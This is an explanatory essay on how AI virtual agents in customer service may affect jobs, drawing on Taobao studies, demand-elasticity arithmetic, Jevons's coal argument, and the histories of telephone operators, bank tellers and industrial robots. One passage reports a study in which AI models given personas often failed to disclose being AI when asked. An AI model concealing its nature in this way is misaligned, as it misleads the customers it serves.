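The best workers used the tool least, so blind trust in it is an unlikely explanation. When they did use it, they spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply later, which suggests it disrupted a routine that had worked well. The sizes of the effects are less certain than the pattern, because the five effects average about 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall effect. That gap is hard to explain unless the best workers accounted for far more of the data than the worst.

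In both studies, a person stayed in every conversation and could discard a bad suggestion before the customer saw it, so neither study can show what happens when an agent replaces the worker. The errors of an agent working alone reach the customer, which makes replacement harder than the studies suggest. But the studies also understate how much time replacement could save. A worker who resolves 15 per cent more issues an hour needs 13 per cent less time for each, while an agent that finishes a contact alone saves all of the worker's time on it. A study of output per hour also cannot show whether the employer went on to handle more contacts or employ fewer people.

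### What customers accept

In a 2024 Gartner survey cited by Communications of the ACM, 64 per cent of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, mainly because they worried that a person would be harder to reach. Yet many seem willing to accept an agent that works. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which about 85 per cent said they were likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten, though only 13.6 per cent currently trusted AI with complex requests. Parloa, which sells such systems, commissioned the poll, and people are poor at predicting how they would react to a service they have never had.

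The Taobao experiment measured reactions to real service, and its results are less encouraging for the use of virtual agents. Customers gave lower ratings to chats that the agent finished alone, even though they were no more likely to come back with the same issue. The researchers suspect that the agent's manner of communicating lowered the ratings. A company that cares more about cost than ratings may still find the agent's service good enough.

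Making an agent friendlier can lower customer satisfaction. In the first study of *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), 386 people read a scripted service conversation in which an AI either did or did not make sociable remarks. Average satisfaction was 4.91 with the remarks and 5.79 without them, a moderately large difference. The readers had no problem of their own to solve, so the effect on a real call could be different.

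None of these experiments tested a digital human. The University of Sydney researchers expected a face to help with emotional engagement, but the result for sociable remarks gives reason to doubt that human touches always build trust. A face might make small talk feel more natural or make the whole exchange feel more false. Until someone compares the same agent with and without a face on real customers, a company has little reason to assume that a face will raise its resolution rate.

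Telling people that they are dealing with AI also tends to lower their trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises several such findings from outside customer service, including 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed using AI. Companies therefore have a motive not to disclose it. Even when a company wants its agent to be honest, the agent may mislead customers. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested an instruction to "always disclose you are AI when asked" and found it only moderately successful, with results that varied widely between models. Longer descriptions of the character a model should play made disclosure less likely, which is a particular problem for digital humans because their makers usually give them a name and a personality.

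### The contacts left for people

Virtual agents are suited to requests that have a standard answer and need only information already in the company's records. Liz Miller, an analyst quoted by Communications of the ACM, gives password resets, account balances and appointments as examples. Workers still handle requests that fall outside the written procedures, involve several rules at once or need someone with the authority to make an exception. They also handle many of the angry customers, including some angered by the agent.

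The contacts left for people take longer, so a resolution rate overstates the labour a virtual agent saves. For example, a centre might receive 60 easy contacts of five minutes each and 40 hard ones of 15 minutes, which is 900 minutes of work. If an agent resolves 50 of the easy contacts, its resolution rate is 50 per cent, but it saves only 250 minutes, or 28 per cent of the work. Matthias Goehler of Zendesk has forecast that AI will automate 80 per cent of contact centre work, within a year or two for chat and email and within three to five years for calls. In the example above, an agent that resolved 80 per cent of contacts, including all the easy ones, would still leave a third of the work.

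Some workers will also have to supervise agents. On Taobao, the people who did this gave better service in the chats they still handled themselves, where ratings rose by 0.09 points. They switched between conversations less often, probably because the agent was handling some of the chats. But when the software called them in to calm an upset customer, they sent fewer messages and were slower to offer solutions than in other escalated chats. By then the customer had often been frustrated for some time, and the workers may have thought it was too late to help. Earlier handovers would help, but they would also lower the resolution rate.

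An employer could give all the supervision to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner. The Taobao researchers warn that these specialists would face one frustrated customer after another and could lose the skills they no longer practise. Miller is more hopeful and expects companies to employ fewer people but train and pay them better.

New workers may find this hardest. If virtual agents take the password resets and balance enquiries, recruits will have fewer easy requests to learn on and will face difficult customers sooner. AI assistants could partly offset this, since they help weaker and less experienced workers most, but both studies of assistants were done when workers still handled many routine requests.

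## When cheaper service means fewer workers and when it means more

If a virtual agent halves the human work in each contact, it halves the number of workers only if the number of contacts stays the same. Cheaper service may lead people to use more of it, and workers would still handle some of the extra contacts. Employment falls unless the increase in contacts offsets the work saved on each one, which in this example means the number of contacts would have to at least double.

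### Displaced tasks and new ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a set of tasks, each of which an employer gives to either a worker or a machine. When a machine takes over a task, the employer no longer needs workers for it, which lowers the demand for labour (the displacement effect). The task also becomes cheaper, so the employer's customers or owners have more money to spend, and some of what they buy takes human work to produce (the productivity effect). Over time, new tasks also appear that people do better than machines, which raises the demand for labour (the reinstatement effect). Acemoglu and Restrepo consider new tasks a more powerful counterweight to automation than cost savings.

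The amount a virtual agent saves changes the productivity effect but not the displacement effect. If a password reset costs $6 when a worker does it and $5.70 when an agent does, automating it takes the whole task from the worker and saves the company 30 cents. If the agent does it for 60 cents, the worker loses the same task, but the company saves $5.40, which can pay for work elsewhere. Economists call automation that saves very little "so-so" technology. For any given set of tasks, a barely profitable agent is worse for workers as a group than a very cheap one.

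Improving an agent that is already in place can help workers. If the agent becomes cheaper to run, service gets cheaper without moving more contacts from people to software, so any growth in demand adds human work. A higher resolution rate also makes service cheaper, but by taking contacts away from workers. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* reports that automation reduces labour's share of output even when it raises the demand for labour. Workers could therefore keep their jobs and still receive a smaller share of the income.

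The effect on jobs also depends on how the tasks in a job fit together. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which output is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the result. If a worker divides an eight-hour day evenly among four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over two of the tasks, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, which contributes 4 × 4 = 16. Total output then stays the same if the machine's quality is only 1 on each of its tasks, half the worker's earlier quality, and rises if the machine does better.

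This model suits an AI assistant that drafts part of a reply, but it suits a virtual agent less well because the agent handles whole contacts, leaving the worker no part of them to concentrate on. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between automating a narrow set of tasks, which frees workers' time for other tasks and may even increase demand for those workers, and automating most of a job, which sharply reduces demand, as happened to telephone operators.

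Employers also have more reason to finish automating a job that consists of few tasks. In Imas's example, automating one task costs $10 million. If that is the last task left, the employer can stop paying the worker, but if 19 others remain, it must keep paying them. Customer service has fewer distinct tasks than nursing, so employers have a stronger incentive to finish automating it.

### The break-even elasticity

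The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* stays constant and the price falls to a fraction *P* of its old level, the number of contacts changes by the factor *P*⁻ᵉ. Let *L* be the human work per contact as a fraction of what it was before the agent arrived. The number of workers needed is the number of contacts times the work in each, so

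employment after ÷ employment before = *L* × *P*⁻ᵉ.

Employment holds steady when this equals one. Taking logarithms gives ln *L* − *e* ln *P* = 0, and therefore

*e* = ln *L* / ln *P*.

In the earlier example of a company with ten million contacts, workers handle 40 per cent of contacts after the company introduces the virtual agent. Each of these costs $7, compared with $6 for an ordinary contact before. If the difference reflects the worker's time, each takes 7/6 as long, so *L* = 0.4 × 7/6, or about 0.47. The average cost of a contact falls from $6 to $3.60, so *P* = 0.6 and the break-even elasticity is about 1.5. The next table shows what happens to a centre that began with 1,000 workers.

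| Elasticity | Contacts (millions) | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 467 |
| 0.5 | 12.9 | 602 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 778 |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 1,004 |
| 2 | 27.8 | 1,296 |

To keep all its workers, the company would have to handle more than twice as many contacts. (Those extra contacts would spread the set-up cost more thinly, which would lower the break-even elasticity to about 1.4.)

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a simpler rule: technology adds jobs to an industry if the elasticity is above one and removes them if it is below one. In Bessen's model, labour is the only cost, so the price falls in proportion to the labour each unit needs, and *L* equals *P*. Imas gives the example of a factory where ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers buy no more calculators, the factory needs one worker. If the price falls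 by 90 per cent and the elasticity is 1.3, sales rise twentyfold and the factory needs 20.

The call centre's break-even point is higher than one because the company pays for the virtual agent. Human work per contact falls by 53 per cent, but the price falls by only 40 per cent, because 80 cents of the new cost goes on setting up and running the virtual agent.

This assumes that the whole saving reaches whoever decides how much service to buy, as it does when a company runs its own call centre. An outsourcing firm might keep part of the saving as profit. If it passed on half, *P* would be 0.8 and the break-even elasticity would rise to 3.4. If it passed on nothing, no elasticity would be high enough to prevent a fall in employment.

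Expensive agents raise the break-even point in the same way. The offshore centre in the earlier example cuts human work by the same 53 per cent but saves only 80 cents on a $3 contact, so it would need a demand elasticity of about 2.5 to break even. If a resolution came to cost $3, the American centre would need an elasticity of 3.4. Fewer companies would buy agents at that price, but those that did would still need just as few workers per contact, and they would have a smaller saving to attract extra business with.

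### Demand for customer service

For most companies, support is a cost of selling something else. A telephone company sells phone contracts, and customers whose phones work have no reason to call its helpline. Cheaper support could lower the price of a contract, but only slightly. If support made up 3 per cent of the cost of a contract (an invented figure), a 40 per cent saving on support would cut the total by 1.2 per cent. Even if demand for contracts had a price elasticity of two, the company would gain only 2.4 per cent more customers. Contacts would probably rise by about the same percentage, but they would have to rise by 114 per cent for the company to keep all its support workers.

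Demand could also grow because virtual agents save callers time. Companies limit help by closing their lines at night, answering in only one language or making the telephone number hard to find. A virtual agent that answers at once, at any hour, removes many of these obstacles, so people might ask questions they used to drop.

But most of these new contacts would probably be easy ones, because only easy questions become quicker to ask. Suppose a caller used to wait ten minutes and then talk to a worker for seven. If a virtual agent picks up immediately and finishes in half the talking time, as it did on Taobao, an easy question takes three and a half minutes instead of 17. A caller with a hard question now talks to the agent first, then waits ten minutes for a worker and talks to the worker for about eight, which makes nearly 22 minutes in all, up from 17.

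The formula assumes that new contacts need as much human work as old ones. If workers had to handle only 10 per cent of the new contacts instead of 40 per cent, the example company would need about 56 million contacts, more than five times as many as before, to keep its 1,000 workers. Companies also have a reason to keep rationing access to workers, since an extra conversation with the agent costs 60 cents and passing it to a worker costs another $7. A company may therefore run the agent all night and still leave callers waiting for a worker.

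Some evidence from banking, however, suggests that self-service can increase demand for staff. Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, followed customers of a large US bank for 30 months. Those who took up online banking used cash machines and the automated telephone line less, but used branches and the call centre more. Their total transactions rose substantially, and so did the estimated average cost of serving them. As a possible explanation, Campbell and Frei had suggested that customers who can see their accounts at any time manage them more actively, and then have more to ask staff about.

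The bank's customers chose when to go online, and some may have done so because they were about to need the bank more, for example to buy a house. A virtual agent can also answer questions in conversation, which online banking couldn't, so it could take many of the follow-up calls that went to the bank's workers. Still, the result gives companies reason to doubt that every self-service contact will replace a human one.

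The bank also had a reason to accept the extra cost. Campbell and Frei found that online customers were more likely to stay with the bank, up to three years later. However, according to American Banker's *Technology Having A Surprising Effect On Costs*, Campbell found that customers became 16 per cent less profitable once they were active online, partly because they got better at avoiding fees. A company that sees service as a way to keep customers might spend its savings on more of it, while one that sees service as an expense will probably keep the savings and employ fewer people. An elasticity of 1.5 looks too high for most ordinary helplines.

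### How demand fills up

An industry's demand elasticity can change a great deal over time. Bessen explains this by supposing that people have many possible uses for a product and value some more than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying even when cloth is expensive, but people buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. As the price falls, people buy cloth for less and less valuable uses, until they have nearly all the cloth they want.

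The same reasoning works for questions to a bank. Suppose customers have 100 questions, with values spread evenly from nothing to $10. If asking takes $8 worth of a customer's time, customers ask the 20 questions worth more than that. If the cost falls by 10 per cent, to $7.20, they ask 28, which is 40 per cent more, so the elasticity is four. If asking costs $2, customers ask 80 questions, and a 10 per cent fall adds only two more, so the elasticity is 0.25. Even if asking cost nothing, they would ask no more than 100.

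Bessen fitted a model of this kind to two centuries of American data on three products.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Later, customers already had enough cloth, so further gains in productivity led to job losses.

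Bessen calls the elasticities very rough estimates. They also rest on the assumption that people's valuations follow a lognormal distribution, which means the elasticity must be above one at high prices and below one at low prices. The general shape is therefore built into the model, but the data determine when the elasticity fell below one, and the model fits them very closely.

Demand for ordinary helplines today is probably closer to demand for cloth in 1995 than in 1810. Most calls are already free, though they take time, and customers who have an answer don't need another. Demand is more likely to be elastic where many people go without help. For example, a hospital that has never phoned patients after minor operations could start doing so with an agent like Dora. These calls would create new work for clinicians, since Dora flagged more than half of the patients in the Dutch trial. Bessen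 expects demand to be elastic enough to add jobs where a technology serves large unmet needs, but warns that such markets might become saturated after a couple of decades.

Elasticity stops mattering for employment if agents learn to handle every contact. *L* is then zero, and so is employment, however many customers call.

### The comparison with coal

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper service to create work for people. He calls the growth in call centre employment in the Philippines "Jevons paradox in action" (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). In his view, a lower cost per interaction means "more customers served, more channels opened and more markets worth reaching".

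The paradox comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient use of coal would lead Britain to burn more of it. He pointed to Scottish ironmaking, where the coal needed for a ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its former amount while the industry's total coal use had risen tenfold. In the formula, *L* for coal was below one third, and iron output must have grown about thirtyfold or more. These figures come from an industry with enormous unmet demand, so they don't establish that efficiency always raises total use. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (Clark and Foster, 2001) recounts that Keynes later thought the argument about coal over-strained.

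DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, asks which side of the paradox human workers are on. Scottish ironmakers learned to use less coal per ton of iron, but every ton still needed some. A worker with an AI assistant resembles that coal, because each contact still takes some of the worker's time. When a virtual agent finishes a contact alone, the worker is more like the horse in another of Jevons's examples. He expected a cheaper steam engine to make the steam plough worth using instead of the horse-drawn one, raising demand for coal and lowering demand for plough horses. In the same passage, he predicted that "hand labour will be still further replaced by mechanical labour".

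For virtual agents, the paradox therefore predicts more use of computing. Whether it also predicts more use of people depends on how easily companies can substitute one for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of software to labour rises when software becomes one per cent cheaper relative to labour. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares a case where software easily replaces workers, with σ = 5, with one where it mostly complements them. It concludes that the paradox raises demand for an occupation only if customers respond strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the worker. In the standard model of a firm that already uses both software and labour, a small fall in the price of software increases employment only if *e* is greater than σ. Even for cotton cloth in 1810,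 *e* was well below 5.

Use of the agents might not grow either. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) examines the paradox for AI systems that evaluate work, and warns against treating it as a law. The paper lists conditions under which making evaluation cheaper would not lead to much more evaluation, including little unmet demand, high costs of integration and review, and legal limits on automation. All of these could apply to customer service.

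Job growth in one country is also weak evidence for Slok's explanation. Call centre jobs in the Philippines could increase because companies are moving work there from more expensive countries, even if the total amount of human work is falling.

### Where the savings go

If the example company handles the same ten million contacts after installing its agent, it spends $28 million on human work instead of $60 million. Of the $32 million difference, $8 million pays for the agent and $24 million is left over. The company might cut its prices, leaving customers more to spend on other things, pay its owners more, or invest in something new. Nearly all of this money eventually becomes somebody's income, unless people hoard it or use it to pay off debts in a slump.

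The number of jobs this spending supports depends on what people buy. Money spent on restaurant meals pays for far more hours of work, at fairly low wages, than the same amount spent on computer chips. New jobs running the agents can replace only a small part of those lost. Even if the entire $8 million went to specialists who each cost twice as much as a call centre worker, it would pay for one specialist for every eight workers displaced. Most of the replacement jobs would have to come from the other $24 million.

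People are unlikely to spend that money on more customer service. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* reports that Imas used research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attributed more than 75 per cent of past shifts between industries to rising income. As people get richer, they buy different things as well as more of the same ones. Some of the savings may go to care, where demand is rising anyway.

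New jobs elsewhere don't necessarily suit the people who lost the old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that a mismatch between workers' skills and the new work slows the adjustment and reduces productivity gains, since people who can't do the available jobs produce less or nothing. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) doubts that automation will cause mass unemployment but expects some workers to face disruptive moves into new industries and occupations.

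The problem can be worse when the work was done abroad. If an American bank replaces an outsourced call centre in Manila with a virtual agent, workers in the Philippines lose their wages, while most of the savings go to the bank's customers and shareholders. If they spend the money at home, most of the new jobs will be in the United States, where the Filipino workers can't apply for them.

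## What earlier machines did to operators, tellers and factory workers

Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone company AT&T installed machines that did the work of most of its local operators. This is the closest historical match to the automation of call centres. Operators dealt with callers all day, and they made up about as large a share of working women as customer service staff or cashiers do of the US workforce today. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced what happened to the women who had the job and to the younger women who would once have taken it.

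### From the switchboard to the dial

An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women did this for a living. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. Because up to 40 per cent of operators left every year, many more women held the job at some point than at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14 per cent of white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

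The dial telephone let callers connect their own calls. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to equipment at the exchange, which moved step by step until it completed the circuit. A telephone company usually spent two or three years preparing an exchange for dial service and then switched it over in a few minutes. AT&T's engineers expected large cities to need up to 80 per cent fewer operators. The operators who stayed handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which took more experience.

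Inventors had built automatic exchanges by the early 1890s, but AT&T only began recommending them in 1917 and finished installing them in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that switching calls was tied to nearly everything else the company did, so AT&T had to reorganise its business around the machines. At first, the equipment also paid for itself only in larger markets, as an expensive virtual agent does.

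Demand for telephone calls grew quickly during this slow change. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. By 1930 the machines had already replaced most of the young operators in the cities that had them, but this loss was not visible in the national total.

Feigenbaum and Gross could measure those losses because cities switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't get them until 1939. The economists used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare changes in 261 smaller cities that switched with changes in about 2,600 that had not. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people because these usually switched all at once.

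The main danger in this comparison is that AT&T may have automated growing cities first, where displaced women might have found work easily anyway. Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for differences in city size and expected job growth, and found no sign that employment had been rising faster in the cities about to be automated.

### What happened to the operators

Women are difficult to follow from one census to the next because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators over ten years using family trees that genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch. They compared these women with working neighbours of similar age and family circumstances, in cities that switched and cities that did not.

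The table gives the effect of the switch on operators a decade later, in percentage points.

| Age before the switch | Still a telephone operator | Working at all |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 5.0 lower | 2.8 lower (unclear) |
| 21 to 25 | 8.3 lower | 3.2 lower (unclear) |
| 26 and over | 12.0 lower | 7.5 lower |

The older women suffered most. Many younger operators would have left within ten years anyway, often to marry, but for women over 25, telephone work was more likely to be a career. More than half of the older operators who lost that career because of the machines had no job ten years later.

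Operators who kept working after a switch to dial service were also about ten percentage points more likely to end up in a lower-paid occupation, and their occupations paid around 5 per cent less than the ones they would otherwise have held. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so these figures use typical pay in each occupation and miss any woman who took a pay cut within the same line of work.

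AT&T kept few of its former operators in other jobs. The switch raised their chance of having a different job in the telephone industry by only one percentage point. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a government survey from the period that followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18, and 33 had found work in shops, offices, factories and elsewhere. Many had been unemployed first, and many earned less in their new jobs.

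### The women who came later

In a city that switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost immediately. But young women in later years were about as likely to have a job as those before the switch. For every 100 white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the switch reduced the number working as operators by 0.66, while the number with any job rose by 0.03.

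The second figure is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.9, so the data do not quite rule out that each lost operator job reduced total employment by one. The result is still good evidence against larger losses, such as if local shops and restaurants had cut jobs too.

Other occupations grew as operator jobs declined. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points and the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.52. Teenagers moved mostly into restaurant work, which paid less than operator work. Women in their early twenties were more likely to become secretaries, at similar pay.

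Cheaper telephone calls do not explain these new jobs. Telephone companies usually raised their charges after switching to dialling, citing the cost of the equipment. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, so the productivity effect must have been tiny. This makes the dial a good example of "so-so" technology.

Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the women whom the telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who could not compete with the telephone company for staff before might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. This would be a reinstatement effect, but the evidence for it is indirect. They reached the explanation mostly by eliminating others, and they found no similar spread of restaurant work into new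 industries. Their wage data are also too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 10 per cent in young women's pay, which could have encouraged employers to hire more of them.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are the usual example of workers whose jobs survived automation. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. These figures appear in Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), which repeats data that Bessen compiled from scattered sources.

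Bessen argues that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes him as saying that an average urban branch went from about 21 tellers to about 13. The number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent, according to Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, uses the growth in branches as an example of elastic demand.

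These figures imply a fall in the number of urban tellers, however. Before the change, 100 urban branches with 21 tellers each would have employed 2,100 people. Afterwards, 143 branches with 13 tellers each would have employed 1,859, or 11 per cent fewer. New branches made up for much of the loss in the cities, but banks would have needed about 62 per cent more branches, rather than 43 per cent, to make up for all of it. Unless the averages are too rough for this calculation, the national increase must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller towns.

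The comparison also has no control group, so it cannot show how many tellers American banks would have employed without cash machines. Total US employment grew by about a quarter between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers grew by 5 per cent. Deregulation allowed banks to open more branches in the same period, so some of those branches would probably have opened without cash machines. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reasonably calls the effect on tellers "somewhat unclear". Still, the episode shows that a machine can take over an occupation's best-known task without the occupation collapsing.

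The number of tellers reached about 600,000 in 2010, according to the Ford School, and has since fallen well below that. Phones are a likely reason. Cash machines took over some of the work in a branch, but people still visited to pay in cheques or sort out a problem. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* describes a 2003 law that helped customers to deposit cheques by phone instead of at a branch. There were still slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, so the decline in tellers at first came mainly from banks employing fewer people in each branch.

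If this account is right, teller employment followed the path of cotton employment in Bessen's model of demand, growing while customers wanted more branches and falling once they had enough.

### How economists measure the effect of robots

The largest body of evidence on automation and jobs concerns industrial robots, machines that run without an operator and that workers can reprogram for different physical tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. Between 1993 and 2007, American industry added about one robot for every thousand workers.

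No one has a good count of the robots in each American town. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, therefore estimated each area's exposure with a method called shift-share. They took the number of robots that each industry added per thousand workers (the shift) and weighted it by that industry's share of local jobs:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry).

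Suppose carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, plastics firms add five and other industries add none. In a town where 10 per cent of workers make cars and 4 per cent make plastics, exposure to robots is 0.10 × 20 + 0.04 × 5 = 2.2 robots per thousand workers. In a town with the same share in plastics but only 1 per cent in carmaking, exposure is 0.4. If employment then falls more in the first town, and nothing else explains the difference, robots are the likely cause.

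A factory might buy robots because it is already in trouble, or because a strong union has raised its wages, and either could reduce jobs even without robots. To separate these effects from those of robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in five European countries that were ahead of the United States, reasoning that a local problem in Detroit would not make Swedish or Italian factories buy robots. They also used each area's mix of industries in 1970, well before most of the robots arrived.

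The results still assume that nothing else was harming robot-heavy industries at the same time. Imports from China are the obvious candidate, since they reduced local employment by about two and a half times as much as robots did. The effect of robots remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for these imports, and when they left out Detroit. The areas that later had the most exposure to robots had also not been declining unusually fast before 1990. The robot counts are less reliable, because suppliers did not assign about 30 per cent of robots to any industry, and there is no breakdown by industry for the United States before 2004.

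Across 722 local labour markets, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with areas that had no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that many of these jobs were outside factories, including in construction, retail and personal services. When factory workers lose their wages, they spend less in local shops and put off building work.

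Over the longer period from 1990 to 2014, employment fell less, by 0.25 points, and wages fell more, by 1.13 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that employers may have rehired some of the people they had let go as wages kept falling. If they had measured only employment, they would have concluded that the damage was fading.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such losses in areas with high exposure to information technology, which is more similar to virtual agents than welding robots are. But spending on information technology covers products as different as spreadsheets and automated telephone menus, so gains from software that helps workers could hide losses from software that replaces them.

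### Why local losses do not give the national effect

A comparison between towns measures the difference between them, so it misses any effect they share. Suppose a country has only two towns, with 1,000 adults each. Robots take ten jobs in the first town, but they also make cars cheaper, and the money buyers save supports five new jobs in each town. The first town loses five jobs overall and the second gains five. A researcher who compares them finds a gap of ten jobs, or one percentage point of employment, although total employment in the country has not changed.

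The comparison can also understate job losses. If the factory with robots takes customers from a factory in the second town, which then dismisses five people, the gap between the towns narrows even though the country has lost more jobs. Workers who move away to look for a job make the comparison even less reliable.

To estimate the national effect from local data, economists have to model how areas trade with each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and lowers the cost of the tasks it takes over by 30 per cent. Their national estimate is about half the local one. They had published different national estimates earlier, including those in VoxEU's *Robots and jobs*. Each row below gives the effect of one more robot per thousand workers.

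| Estimate | Fall in share of people with a job | Fall in wages |
|---|---|---|
| Local, published version | 0.39 points | 0.77% |
| National, published version | 0.20 points | 0.42% |
| National, earlier version, with trade between areas | 0.34 points | 0.5% |
| National, earlier version, also with effects on local services | 0.18 points | 0.25% |

In the earlier version, changing what the model included almost halved the result, with no new data. The local figures are therefore much more reliable than the national ones. The published national figure amounts to only about 400,000 jobs over 14 years, mainly because the country had few robots. That figure also measures employment, so it can't be converted directly into a rise in the unemployment rate.

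### Germany, Japan and the comparison between countries

Equitable Growth's *The rise of robots in the German labour market* quotes 7.6 robots per thousand workers in Germany, against about 1.4 in the United States in the late 2000s. If robots destroyed jobs in Germany at the American rate, the country should have lost a great many.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the shift-share method to German counties between 1994 and 2014 and used social security records to follow individual workers. Areas with more exposure to robots lost factory jobs but gained about as many in services, particularly services that firms buy from other firms, so total employment did not change. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the paper, estimated a loss of two manufacturing jobs for each robot.

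Dauth and colleagues copied the American method, so a difference in method cannot be the main reason they found no overall loss. They point to labour institutions as part of the explanation. Factory losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions, and many plants kept their workers and gave them new tasks. The new jobs in services matter at least as much, since without them Germany would also have had fewer jobs overall. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no occupation that grew to offset the losses, at least in the same area.

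In Japan, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that robots went with more employment. They started from the price of robots rather than the number. When welding robots became cheaper compared with assembly robots, carmakers had more to gain than electronics firms because they do more welding. Industries and areas where robots became cheaper bought more of them and also employed more people. The formula for demand in the previous section would predict this if lower costs brought in enough extra sales. But the Japanese study differs from the American one in method, period and industries as well as country, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the opposite result.

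Comparing whole industries across countries also avoids the problem of local comparisons. Graetz and Michaels did this and, according to Dauth and colleagues, found that robots raised productivity and had no effect on total employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the study also found lower employment among low-skilled workers.

These studies variously report a loss of jobs, no change and a gain. Averaging them into a single "effect of robots" would be a mistake, because the effect depends on how much sales grow, whether nearby employers are hiring and what the robots replace. The studies do rule out the claim that a wave of automation always reduces total employment.

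### Firms that adopt and firms that do not

Companies often defend automation by pointing out that they employ more people than before, and research on individual firms partly supports them. Feigenbaum and Gross cite studies of several European countries in which automation increased adopting firms' demand for labour, usually because lower costs let them sell more.

Some of those sales come from competitors. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each and one buys robots. It cuts its prices, wins customers and grows to 110 workers, while its rival shrinks to 80. A study comparing the two would attribute a 30-worker advantage to the robots, although the industry has lost ten jobs. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, whom Feigenbaum and Gross cite, found this pattern among Spanish manufacturers. Firms that bought robots created jobs while other firms lost them.

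Stronger firms are also more likely to automate, so some of the growth that follows would have happened anyway. For both reasons, the growth of an outsourcing firm that has installed virtual agents is weak evidence about employment in the outsourcing industry. A researcher would also need to know what happened to the firms that lost contracts to it.

### Who lost and who adjusted

The older telephone operators lost more than the young women who came after them. Feigenbaum and Gross note a similar finding by Anders Humlum, that the losses from industrial robots fell mainly on older displaced workers. People who have spent years learning one job lose more when it disappears, and they have less time to benefit from learning another.

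The German evidence seems to contradict this, because there the change fell mostly on young people entering the labour market. Existing factory workers became more likely to stay with their employer as robots spread, and their average earnings hardly changed. But that average combines two groups with very different fortunes. Workers whose plants kept them moved into new tasks and earned more, while those who had to leave their plant or industry lost a good deal and did not easily recover. (Plants may have kept the people they valued most, so part of this gap could reflect who stayed.)

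The German workers were protected because their employers had other work to offer. A car factory that buys welding robots still needs people to maintain machines, check quality and plan production. A telephone exchange without a switchboard needed few of its operators, and AT&T gave most of the new technical jobs to men.

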